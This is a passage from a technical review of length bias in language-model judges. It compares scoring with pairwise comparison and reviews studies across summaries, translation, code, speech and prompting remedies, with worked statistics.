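Tripathi and colleagues also built a set of 400 prompts with formatting rules that a script can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to assess only how well an answer followed the rules. Both the original and rewritten answers followed every rule, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave equal scores to 85–93% of the pairs when scoring answers individually, but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. These figures are not specific to prolixity, although the smaller judges often favoured the prolix answers in comparisons.

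Tripathi and colleagues take the equal scores as a sign that scoring is more robust. The judges did reach the expected verdict, but padding may have had little room to raise the scores, since an answer that follows every rule should already score close to 7.

Rounding is another possible reason. Tripathi and colleagues describe calculating a probability-weighted average of the seven scores, and two such averages would almost never be equal. The high rate of ties suggests that they rounded the averages or used whole-number scores for this test. If they did the same on MT-Bench, rounding could explain some of the gap between 9% and 35%.

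The paper has two further experiments, one on answers that break the formatting rules and one on raising a model's leaderboard rank. Both used only assertive rewrites, so they provide no evidence about length.

### Longer clips of speech

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing length alone, using judges that listen to audio. The study covered six judges of speech quality, four of which can both score a single clip and compare two. The researchers converted 149 pairs of sentences to speech. The sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one was concise and the other used richer wording. They also lengthened the concise clips without changing the wording, by adding silence or repeating the speech.

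The table gives the average preference for the first clip across the five judges that can compare two clips, where 0.5 means no preference and a tie counts as half a win.

| First clip | Second clip | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Concise, with added silence | Concise | 0.41 |
| Concise, repeated | Concise | 0.46 |
| Richer wording | Concise | 0.71 |
| Richer wording | Concise, padded with silence to the same duration | 0.70 |

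The judges strongly preferred richer wording but not longer duration. Human listeners preferred the richer clips only slightly, at 0.55, which is consistent with no preference.

When judges scored each clip separately, however, richer wording had no consistent advantage, and a clip's change in score was only weakly related to its result in the comparison. One judge's scores hardly changed when Huo and colleagues added silence, but the same judge strongly rejected the padded clips when it compared them with the originals. In that case, comparison made a bias against length more visible, so the format does not simply push judges towards longer answers.

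These results support the idea that a judge can have a preference that its scores don't show, but they may not apply to text. Silence has no close equivalent in a written answer, and a repeated recording is probably more irritating than a repeated paragraph.

### How much length changes a score

A judge that scores answers one at a time can still favour long ones, so avoiding comparisons is not a sufficient safeguard. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) describes a model that scored its own answers from 1 to 10, some of them written in the role of an expert. It consistently preferred the longer expert answers, even when they were wrong, so the researchers switched to comparing answers in both orders. The expert answers also differed in content, so this observation of one system does not isolate the effect of length.

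Xu, Li and colleagues used controlled edits to measure the effect on scores. They drew 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and collected an answer to each from one of six models. Seven judges scored the original and edited answers from 1 to 10. The main prompt included instructions to be very strict and return only a number.

The edits cover seven kinds of cue, including length, claims about the author and notes about what other reviewers thought. Each kind has a positive version, meant to raise the score, and a negative version, meant to lower it. For length, the positive edit adds a few explanatory or transitional phrases, and the negative edit shown in the paper's appendix is a terser rewrite. "Positive" and "negative" don't describe the quality of the edited answer, which human raters found nearly unchanged on average.

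Xu, Li and colleagues report the effect of length separately only for Llama-3.1-8B. Their table of all seven judges doesn't isolate that effect, because its positive column averages five kinds of cue. Much of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B in that column comes from a note saying the answer had been carefully revised, which raised the judge's score by 0.77 points.

| Version of the answer | Mean score | Change |
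|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.84 | |
| Longer | 6.00 | +0.16 |
| Shorter | 5.24 | −0.60 |

With 4,500 answers, an increase of 0.16 is too large to attribute to chance, but it is small on a ten-point scale. Shortening an answer had nearly four times the effect of lengthening it. The amount of text added or removed can't easily explain this difference, at least judging by the answer about moss described earlier, where the longer version added 16 words and the shorter version removed only 9.

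The prompt may explain some of the asymmetry. The templates in the appendix include the answer but not the question, so the judge has to infer the question from the answer. This is harder when it is given only "Answer: (B)" and two terse sentences than when it is given the original wording, which has more context. The shorter version could therefore lose points for being harder to interpret, and a judge given the question might penalize it less.

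#### Steering a judge's internal activations

Xu, Li and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B without editing the answer. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked at shortened answers that had lost at least two points and calculated a direction, $v$, along which their activations differed from those of the originals. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations for an unedited answer:

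$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The shortening direction moved the distribution of scores by 1.46 points. A random direction of the same strength moved it by only 0.19 points on average, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

Xu, Li and colleagues reported steering with the direction for shorter answers but not with the one for longer answers. They also tested whether subtracting a direction could restore the scores of edited answers, but only for three other kinds of cue. The direction for shorter answers comes from shortened answers that lost at least two points, so it could represent missing content or an abrupt tone rather than length. The size of the shift also does not measure ordinary length bias, because the researchers chose the steering strength to make the shift as large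 as possible within certain limits.

### From a change in score to a win rate

To compare the two formats, a researcher has to express their results in the same unit. One option is to convert a shift in score into the chance that the longer version scores higher than the shorter one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that chance is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

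where $\Delta$ is the average shift, $s$ is the standard deviation of each score, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores vary.

Suppose that padding raises the average score by 0.2 points. The result depends heavily on which standard deviation goes into the formula.

| Source of the variation | $s$ | Longer version scores higher |
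|---|---|---|
| Scores of different answers | 1.5 | 54% |
| Repeated scores of the same answer | 0.3 | 68% |

The smaller figure, 0.3, is the right one for comparing two versions of the same answer. Most of the larger spread comes from differences in quality between answers, which cancel out when comparing two versions of the same answer. The 54% would be the chance that a padded answer outscores an unrelated, unpadded one.

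The 68% figure applies if padding adds 0.2 points to every answer, but padding may help some answers and hurt others. If its effect has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(0.3)^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.66$, and the longer version scores higher about 62% of the time. Researchers who have both scores for each answer can calculate the standard deviation of the differences and use it in place of $\sqrt{2}\,s$.

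The formula also ignores ties, so it fits the scores that Xu, Li and colleagues collected poorly. Their judges gave whole numbers, and their settings minimized random variation. Very different patterns could produce the observed shift of +0.16, as these invented counts for 100 answers show.

| Score rises by 1 | Score falls by 1 | No change | Mean shift | Longer version's share of wins, without ties |
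|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 84 | +0.16 | 100% |
| 40 | 24 | 36 | +0.16 | 63% |

The signed bias score is also +0.16 in both rows because every change is exactly one point. The two measures would differ if the changes were larger, so a researcher comparing formats should count how many scores rose, fell and stayed the same.

Llama-3.1-8B was also tested on direct comparison. Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of +1.78 for it, which implies that it would choose the elaborated version over an equally good original about 86% of the time, a signed bias score of +0.71. This is far above the +0.16 from the scoring test, but the two tests also used different edits and prompts, and the coefficient depends on the prior.

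### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would use several hundred answers, each in a longer and a shorter version with the same content. At least one method of making these versions should be a script that adds empty clauses, and another should be RATE's double rewriting. The same judge would then score each version on its own and compare the two versions in each pair, with the question visible and the same criteria in both prompts. For comparisons, it would see each pair in both orders and could call a tie.

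The researcher would convert the scores to verdicts by counting the higher-scoring version as the winner, then calculate a signed bias score for each format. Doing this with both rounded and unrounded scores would show how much of the gap between formats comes from the scale. With 400 answers and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the difference between formats, the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±0.09.

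Comparing two answers might magnify every difference between them, so a larger signed score in comparisons would not prove that the judge gives length more weight there. The experiment therefore also needs pairs in which one answer lacks a useful fact. Suppose that when the judge scores one answer at a time, padding raises the score by 0.2 points and the fact raises it by 0.4, so padding has half the effect of the fact. If padding adds 1.0 to the log-odds in comparisons and the fact adds 2.0, the ratio is unchanged and the comparison is only more sensitive. If the fact adds only 1.0, padding has as much effect as the fact, and comparing the answers has made the bias worse.

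*FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge to give consistent results when it scores and when it compares, and separately trains it to ignore irrelevant edits. The consistency training alone could leave a judge that favours padding equally in both formats, so agreement between the formats would not show that a judge is free of length bias.

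## Does the effect depend on the task?

The size of the effect depends on the task. For one judge, the same kind of edit changed scores about twice as much on graduate science questions as on school maths. But when studies of different tasks disagree about length, the reason is often the texts rather than the judge. Extra words usually add facts to a news summary but not to a translation, so a judge with the same length bias on both tasks would still pick the longer text more often in summaries than in translations.

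### The same edits on nine sets of questions

The scoring experiment by Xu, Li and colleagues is useful for comparing tasks because it used the same judge, prompt and editing instructions across nine benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's average shifts were +0.16 for longer answers and −0.60 for shorter ones, and the table gives the shifts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
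|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | +0.32 | −0.82 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | +0.27 | −0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common sense | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | +0.19 | −0.69 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | +0.12 | −0.62 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | +0.10 | −0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | +0.08 | −0.45 |
| SocialMaze | Social reasoning | +0.07 | −0.43 |
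| GSM8K | School maths | +0.04 | −0.39 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for shifts of about 0.14 or more. Shortening lowered the score by at least that much on all nine benchmarks, but lengthening raised it by that much on only the first four.

A difference between two benchmarks has a larger standard error, about 0.10, so it must be at least about 0.19 to count as reliable. Xu, Li and colleagues use a slightly looser cut-off of 0.15. GPQA and GSM8K differ by 0.28 for longer answers and 0.43 for shorter ones, and both differences exceed both cut-offs. Most neighbouring rows do not differ reliably.

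Comparing only the two most extreme of the nine benchmarks exaggerates the gap between tasks. When all nine are tested together, the shortening figures vary far more than chance would explain. The evidence that the lengthening figures vary by task is borderline, since nine benchmarks with the same true effect would spread this widely about 5% of the time.

The order of the benchmarks is better evidence. Ranking them by the gain from lengthening gives almost the same order as ranking them by the loss from shortening, with only MMLU and CommonsenseQA changing places. Chance variation in the original scores can't explain this, because original scores that were low by chance would make a benchmark's gain look larger and its loss look smaller. Here, benchmarks with larger gains generally have larger losses too.

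#### Why GPQA moves more than GSM8K

Part of the difference probably arises because the judge's GPQA scores were easier to move in general, not just by changing length. A note saying that the answer had been carefully revised, added without changing the answer itself, raised scores by 0.41 on GSM8K and 1.15 on GPQA. A note describing the answer as raw, unreviewed AI output lowered them by 0.31 and 0.85. GPQA scores may be easier to move because a small model can check school arithmetic but has to rely on appearances when the question is about quantum chemistry.

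This explanation doesn't cover every benchmark. On PubMedQA, the note about revision raised scores by 1.08, nearly as much as on GPQA, but lengthening the answer added only 0.10.

The benchmarks may also differ because the judge's prompt omits the question. The five benchmarks at the top of the table usually offer lettered options, which mean little without the question, while a worked sum includes the numbers it uses. If so, showing the judge the question should shrink the differences between benchmarks.

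The edits may also have varied more across tasks than the instructions suggest, because adding the same few phrases changes a two-sentence answer more than a ten-step solution. People checked 250 edited pairs, about 28 per benchmark on average, which is too few to show that the edits were equally harmless on each.

### How a task can change the result without changing the judge

These figures come from edited answers, but most evidence about other tasks comes from comparing answers that already differed in length. In those comparisons, the task can affect the result directly.

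Ignoring position, the earlier model of a judge's choice gives the log-odds of picking the longer answer as its real quality advantage plus the judge's length coefficient. The table uses invented numbers for a single judge with a fixed length coefficient.

| Effect of extra words in the task | Real advantage of longer answer | Length coefficient | Total | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
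| Usually add something useful | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Add nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Usually do harm | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

The judge is the same throughout, but the tasks differ in how much room they leave for useful detail, so the last column alone doesn't show that the judge is strongly biased in the first task and unbiased in the third. Editing a fixed answer removes all or nearly all of the real advantage of longer answers, so any difference between tasks that remains is much more likely to come from the judge.

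### News summaries

A summary omits most of the article, so a longer one can add a lot of useful detail. Zarei and colleagues had four open-weight models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article, in both orders. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, presumably those where the judge picked the same summary in both orders.

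The researchers then set each summary's budget at 10% of its article's length. When asked for a word count, GPT-OSS-120b wrote first drafts within a tenth of the target for 60% of the articles, and GLM-4.5-Air for only 7%. A program therefore counted the words in each draft, told the model how far off it was, and asked for another version, up to 100 times. Only 4 of the 800 summaries never met the target. Under this budget, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs, with a range of 54.7% to 59.1% across the judges.

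The fall from 74% to 57% doesn't measure the size of the length bias, because the models regenerated the summaries to fit the budget, so the content could change along with the length. A model that cuts a summary from 130 words to 100 will often drop a finding or a name. If the longer drafts contained more facts, the budget would also weaken the preference for longer summaries in a judge that preferred summaries only for having more facts.

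Length also depended on which model wrote the summary. If one of the four models wrote both longer and better summaries, the longer summaries would often win because they were better. Requiring all four models to write to the same length would keep length from varying with the model.

The experiment shows that differences in length, along with any accompanying differences in content, caused much of the judges' preference. It can't show how much of that preference was bias and how much was a reasonable liking for fuller summaries.

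The remaining 57% is hard to interpret as well. On average, the winner had been 13 to 14 words longer than the loser, and under the budget this fell to about one word. However, an average of this kind counts a shorter winner as a negative gap, so it can be small even when the summaries differ. If the size of the gap didn't affect which summary won, the typical difference $g$ follows from

$$(0.74 - 0.26)\,g \approx 13.5, \qquad (0.57 - 0.43)\,g \approx 1$$

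which gives about 28 words before the budget and about 7 after it. Some effect of length could therefore remain in the 57%.

A length budget is still useful for ranking summarizers because it prevents a model from winning by writing more. The extra rounds of rewriting don't appear to have distorted the verdicts, since the number of rounds an article needed was almost unrelated to how strongly the judges preferred one summary. But the ranking no longer rewards a model for choosing a suitable summary length for each article.

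### When length is a fair signal

Correcting for length can make a judge's verdicts worse when longer answers tend to be better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found this on SummEval and Nectar by measuring how many of the best answers the verdicts recovered with and without the correction.

| Dataset | Source of the reference ranking | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Human quality scores | 0.52 | 0.43 |
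| Nectar | Rankings by GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

To see how the correction does harm, take SummEval's length coefficient of +0.79 per standard deviation in word count, and two summaries of one article. The first is one standard deviation longer than average and has an apparent quality of 1.0, and the second is one standard deviation shorter and has an apparent quality of 0.2. The correction subtracts 0.79 from the first and adds 0.79 to the second:

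$$1.0 - 0.79 = 0.21, \qquad 0.2 + 0.79 = 0.99$$

After the correction, the short summary ranks well above the long one. This is an improvement if the judge had overvalued length, but an error if the long summary had won because it contained the article's main result.

The SummEval result covers only 20 articles, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop makes sense, though, and suggests that judges' preference for longer summaries is partly justified. But on LLMBar's misleading pairs, the longer answer is usually wrong, and correcting for length and formatting helped.

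Nectar is weaker evidence that length should count. Its reference ranking of seven chatbot answers per prompt comes from GPT-4, which Xu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge also rewards detail. If both judges overvalued length in the same way, correcting one would lower its agreement with GPT-4. The drop in agreement on Nectar therefore does not necessarily mean that the correction made the ranking less accurate. The human scores for SummEval may also be biased, because people may overrate long summaries too.

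Length is a fair signal of quality when longer answers are also better by a standard independent of the judge's preferences. Before applying any correction, researchers can check this by having people compare a small sample of answers on the specific qualities the task requires, such as whether a summary includes the article's main finding.

### Translation

A translator has much less freedom to add useful detail, because the source text fixes what the translation should contain. The evidence for translation also suggests a penalty for length rather than a preference for it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, studied quality estimation, the scoring of a translation against its source text without a reference translation. They tested two scorers trained for the purpose, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, and two judges based on Gemini 2.5.

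#### Longer passages with no errors

For the first test, Zhang and colleagues took professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages and treated them as free of errors. They started with the first segment of each document, which was one or two sentences long, and added the next four segments one at a time, lengthening the source and the translation together. If every segment is correct, the score should stay the same.

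| Scorer | Type | Fall in score from one segment to five |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | Trained scorer | 4.0–8.0 |
| CometKiwi | Trained scorer | 1.5–5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 with AutoMQM | Prompted judge, shown examples | 1.7–5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 1.8–8.5 |

The ranges cover the ten languages, and the scores are on a 100-point scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20. In the worst case, the prompted Gemini judge scored a correct translation as if it had about two extra minor errors once the translation reached five segments. Zhang and colleagues report that the MetricX-24 QE score fell in about 80% of the 472 documents.

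Zhang and colleagues call this a systematic bias against length, arguing that the occasional real flaw in a professional translation could not account for score drops this large. But the scoring scheme adds up errors without dividing by length, so a judge that wrongly flags a minor error every few sentences, at the same rate in short and long texts, will take more points off a longer text. Two false errors in four added segments would be one for every two to four sentences. Flagging errors that aren't there is a serious fault in a judge, but it is different from penalizing length itself.

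The two explanations lead to different remedies. Having the judge report errors per sentence would remove the effect of false alarms that occur at a steady rate, but not a real bias against long texts. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of MetricX to predict errors per unit of length, the fall became smaller for passages of more than three segments, which is at least consistent with the simpler explanation of steady false alarms. They did not try this on the Gemini judges.

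The test also differs from padding, because a five-segment passage has more content than a short one, not just more words. The results are a reason not to compare the scores of long and short documents, but they don't show how a judge chooses between a concise and a wordy translation of the same sentence.

#### Shorter and longer translations of one source

The second test addresses that choice only for the trained scorers. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B rephrase each reference translation five times. They selected two versions with similar scores against the reference, then kept only the pairs that two bilingual raters both considered unchanged in quality. The table shows how often each scorer gave the shorter version the higher score.

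| Scorer | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.0% | 51.7% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |

Each average comes from roughly 800 to 900 pairs, so it must differ from 50% by more than about three points to rule out chance. Only the averages for MetricX on translations from English and CometKiwi on translations into English differ by that much. Results also vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. For translations from Japanese into English, CometKiwi preferred the shorter version in 75.7% of pairs, including nine of the ten pairs whose lengths differed by 40 to 60 tokens.

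Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias to the human ratings used to train these scorers, which included few long, perfect translations. Larger versions of MetricX were no better. But the training-data explanation doesn't obviously apply to a general-purpose model that is only prompted. The Gemini judges weren't tested on the paired translations, so we don't know whether they would prefer the short or the long version.

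### Code

Code allows a cleaner test of length bias than prose does. Adding lines that do nothing doesn't affect whether a program produces the right output, so a researcher can lengthen it without any dispute about whether the added text helped the reader.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tests judges on programs in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, using changes that don't affect what the program does. One change makes the code look more complex by adding parts that have no effect. An unused variable would be an example. These additions can lead a judge to accept an incorrect program.

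That failure comes from the judge, because the extra code can't be useful in this task. The judge may prefer length itself, or the extra lines may make the mistake harder to find or make the program look carefully written. A useful control would add the same lines to correct programs. If the lines mainly make code harder to check, the judge should also start rejecting some correct programs. If they make code look carefully written, the judge should accept more programs, both correct and incorrect.

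It's harder to tell whether judges respond more to elaboration when the subject is programming, because Xu, Zeng and colleagues report two length coefficients for Llama-3.1-8B on the Moon statements, one above and one below its coefficient for Python.

### Conversation, speech and creative writing

The results for spoken answers and customer service point in opposite directions, and both are correlations because neither study edited answers to change their length.

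In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) turned text conversations from Chatbot Arena into speech and asked audio models which reply was better. To test for length bias, they selected pairs that people had rated as ties and in which one reply was at least five tokens longer. Every judge they tested preferred the longer reply more often than the shorter one, by more than chance would explain.

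Using human ties is a sensible way to remove the largest differences in quality, but some remain, because a person may call a tie between two answers that are good in different ways, or without reading either closely. The people also judged the replies as text, while the models heard them. Huo and colleagues' experiment with edited speech suggests that richer wording, rather than duration, may explain the preference.

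Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, found the opposite pattern in simulated customer complaints. GPT-5 rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the service agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the outcome was fair. The researchers related these ratings to the logarithm of the number of words the agent had written, after accounting for which model played the agent and which complaint it faced. The coefficient for the overall rating was −0.285, so a conversation with twice as many words scored lower by

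$$0.285 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.20$$

The drop was 0.38 for the treatment of the customer, but only 0.05 for the fairness of the outcome. Ng and colleagues infer that the judge doesn't rate service higher just because there is more text, and that it may treat wordiness as poor communication.

A simpler explanation is that conversations that go badly tend to last longer, and the word count covers the whole conversation. If an agent misunderstands the customer in its first reply, it has to write several more to recover, and the judge marks it down for the misunderstanding. Accounting for the complaint removes differences in difficulty between scenarios, but not differences in how each conversation unfolded. Padding one reply in a finished conversation, and changing nothing else, would separate the effect of wordiness from the effect of a conversation going badly.

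The existing controlled evidence is easiest to overinterpret for creative writing. Saito and colleagues compared separate attempts rather than edited versions of the same answer. Soumik expanded fixed answers, but only ten were to creative-writing questions. With ten pairs, the interval around a signed bias score can be as wide as ±0.6, which could hide almost any difference from the other tasks.

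The language of the answer poses a similar problem, since answer order explains most of the gap between Hindi and English in KC's test.

Even in a large experiment, padding would be harder to identify in stories than in code. Whether a line of code does nothing doesn't depend on who reads it, but a sentence about the weather may be what makes a scene work even if it adds nothing to the plot. Researchers would therefore need readers to confirm that the longer story is no better before treating a judge's preference for it as bias.

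## Does reasoning or a changed prompt reduce the effect?

Reasoning or a changed prompt can reduce the effect, but not reliably. One elaborate prompt almost removed the effect of padding in five small models, and letting a model reason before it answers makes its verdicts steadier. But when Soumik asked judges for step-by-step analysis, most of them shifted towards the longer answer. In another study, a plain warning about length made almost no difference.

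To test a judging procedure, a researcher keeps the edited answers fixed and changes only the judge's instructions or its reasoning. This gives two signed bias scores for the same pairs, and the difference between them is the effect of the change.

### Why better agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often choose a judging prompt by how often its verdicts match human ones. Every error lowers this agreement rate equally, so the rate can rise while length bias gets worse.

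Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs. With the old prompt, the judge wrongly picks the longer answer 22 times and the shorter one 18 times, so it agrees with people in 60 pairs. With the new prompt, it wrongly picks the longer answer 24 times and the shorter one 6 times. Agreement rises to 70 pairs, but the judge now picks the longer answer 68 times instead of 54.

Soumik's results show that the two measures can diverge in practice. The basic prompt asks for a verdict with reasoning, and the step-by-step prompt requires an explicit analysis before the verdict. The rubric prompt has the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. The combined prompt uses both the analysis and the rubric. It is run with the answers in both orders, and disagreeing verdicts count as a tie. The table shows changes from the basic prompt. The length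 scores come from the 50 expansion pairs. The agreement figures come from 400 MT-Bench comparisons and are in percentage points.

| Judge | Length score, step by step | Length score, combined | Agreement, step by step | Agreement, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | −0.08 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.18 | +0.26 | +7.3 | +11.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.30 | +0.32 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
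| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.02 | +0.12 | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.08 | +0.12 | +2.0 | +7.5 |

Across the five judges, the average length score rose from +0.18 with the basic prompt to +0.30 with step-by-step analysis and +0.33 with the combined prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined prompt agreed with people more often than any other configuration in the study (71.0%), but its length score also rose.

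Most of the individual changes could be due to chance. If the change per pair has a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% interval with 50 pairs is about ±0.25, and only GPT-4o's two changes and Claude's larger one exceed that.

A higher score also doesn't always mean more bias, because 16 of the 50 pairs are failed expansions. If Claude and GPT-4o chose the original in all 16 under every prompt, Claude's score on the 34 real expansions rose from −0.65 to −0.26 with the combined prompt, and GPT-4o's from −0.53 to −0.06. Both judges would then have penalized padding less and moved closer to neutral. Under the same assumption, Llama's score would have risen from +0.18 to +0.35, further from neutral.

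Swapping the order alone changed length scores by at most 0.16 in either direction. Soumik's tables don't include a length score for the rubric alone. Soumik concludes that no strategy lowered length bias in every judge.

With either of the more elaborate prompts, judges still recognised useful content, preferring a complete answer to a truncated one in 88–100% of pairs.

### Reasoning switched on and off

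Asking for an analysis in the prompt differs from using a model's built-in reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering. Some models let users turn this mode off, so researchers can compare the same judge with and without it.

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen 3 as a judge with and without reasoning. They measured accuracy for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but reported bias tests only for the largest. When they padded the worse answer with redundant text, an average of 73.9% of verdicts stayed the same without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

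Some of those verdicts might have changed after any edit. Another of their tests provides a rough control for this by adding an irrelevant remark about one of the assistants volunteering at an animal shelter. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed in the two categories where they tested padding.

| Category | Edit | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | Redundant text | 40.6% | 28.1% |
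| Difficult chat | Irrelevant remark | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| Maths and code | Redundant text | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| Maths and code | Irrelevant remark | 15.6% | 3.4% |

On maths and code, the judge without reasoning changed its verdict less often after padding than after the remark about the animal shelter, so the improvement with reasoning probably reflects steadier verdicts in general rather than less length bias. On difficult chat questions, padding changed more verdicts than the remark did, by about 25 percentage points without reasoning and 17 points with reasoning. Reasoning apparently removed about a third of the extra effect of padding. The comparison is approximate because the padding test used only questions with verifiable answers.

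Even that reduction may not mean the judge gave length less weight. Reasoning also raised its accuracy on ordinary difficult chat pairs from 60% to 79%, which by itself would make its verdicts more consistent. Since Jayarao and colleagues padded only the worse answer, a judge that had started to penalize long answers would also have looked more consistent.

Chen and colleagues' test of reasoning about images gives some sign that thinking weakens the preference for longer reasoning. GPT-5 was more accurate when the long reasoning was right than when the short reasoning was right. With thinking switched on, its accuracy rose in the short case and fell in the long case, which shrank the gap by about 10 points but left most of it in place.

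#### Comparing different reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues compared different models and concluded that strong reasoning reduces bias. For their length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the better answer in each pair to be shorter and the worse one to be longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed pairs where the original preference no longer held, leaving 291 pairs. The table shows how often each judge was right on the original pairs, and what share of those correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

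| Judge | Classed as a reasoning model? | Accuracy before | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2 | No | 84.9% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 86.9% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 89.0% | 30.5% |

The results for length don't support the conclusion well. Kimi K2 lost fewer correct verdicts than two of the three reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, but o4-mini lost nearly three times as many of its correct verdicts. These models also differ in size and training, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning less well than switching it on and off in one model would. Some of the lost verdicts may be defensible, if shortening the better answer removed something useful.

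### Recording the evidence before choosing

Another approach controls the order in which the judge works. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared three prompts on pairs of summaries. One language model wrote both summaries in a pair, with the same meaning but different wording. Two people each checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The researchers then added fluent but redundant text to one summary.

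With the direct prompt, the judge says which summary is better and briefly explains why. The criteria prompt adds an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. With the evidence-first prompt, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, supported by quotations, without giving a verdict. It must then score the summaries from those notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict.

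Tapwal and colleagues measure the effect of padding in two ways. The first is the rise in the share of verdicts for the padded summary:

$$\text{LDS} = \max(0,\; p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}})$$

The second, LAO, divides that rise by the total of all rises, including any increase in ties or in wins for the other summary. If the padded summary's share goes from 10% to 20% while ties fall from 80% to 70%, LDS is 0.10 and LAO is 1. If its share rises only to 11% and ties fall to 79%, LAO is still 1. LDS is therefore better for judging the size of the effect, while LAO describes its direction.

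The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. The table gives the range across all five.

| Prompt | LDS | LAO |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.04–0.11 | 0.35–0.70 |
| Criteria | 0.09–0.14 | 0.90–0.97 |
| Evidence first | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.18 |

Padding had almost no effect with the evidence-first prompt. LAO was 0.00 for Mistral, 0.10 for Zephyr, 0.12 for Qwen, 0.15 for Gemma and 0.18 for Llama. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but if they used all 1,000 pairs, the difference in LDS between the evidence-first and criteria prompts is too large to be due to chance.

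The criteria prompt did worse than the direct one, even though its criteria included conciseness. Tapwal and colleagues call it a structured chain of thought, but the printed version has the judge give its verdict before its explanation. The result is therefore better evidence against simply listing criteria than against reasoning before a decision.

The evidence-first prompt's success also needs checking, because the prompt led the judges to call ties in 82–94% of pairs before any padding. A tie was usually correct, but a judge that always called a tie would also have an LDS of zero. Using pairs where one summary is clearly better, and padding first the worse summary and then the better one, would show whether these judges resist padding or have mostly stopped choosing.

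#### When the reasons change but the verdict does not

Padding can change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs where the verdict stayed the same and compared the explanations from before and after padding. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the distance between the two lists, from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The distance was 0.14–0.18 with the direct prompt, 0.22–0.28 with the criteria prompt and 0.08–0.11 with the evidence-first prompt.

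An explanation can change for honest reasons, because the padded summary is a different text and a careful judge might now mention that it repeats itself. The distance between the explanations can't be used to tell that remark from praise for the extra "detail".

Tapwal and colleagues therefore also counted explanations whose language matched the cue they had added. These made up 30–55% of explanations with the direct prompt, 48–70% with the criteria prompt and 15–26% with the evidence-first prompt. Tapwal and colleagues don't report how many explanations used such language before they added the padding, so the differences between prompts are more informative than the percentages. The percentages are still a reason not to look for length bias by reading a judge's explanations, since a judge may describe redundant text as thoroughness.

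### Telling the judge to ignore length

The easiest remedy to try is a sentence in the prompt telling the judge to ignore length. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 comparison prompt included one, but testing whether it works requires running the same pairs with and without it.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard prompt, which has no instructions about bias, with one that describes the bias under test and warns the judge about it. It also tests a second pass, in which the judge critiques its first verdict for signs of that bias and then decides again. The length test uses 500 items based on school maths problems, and the table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

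| Judge | Standard prompt | With a warning | With a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
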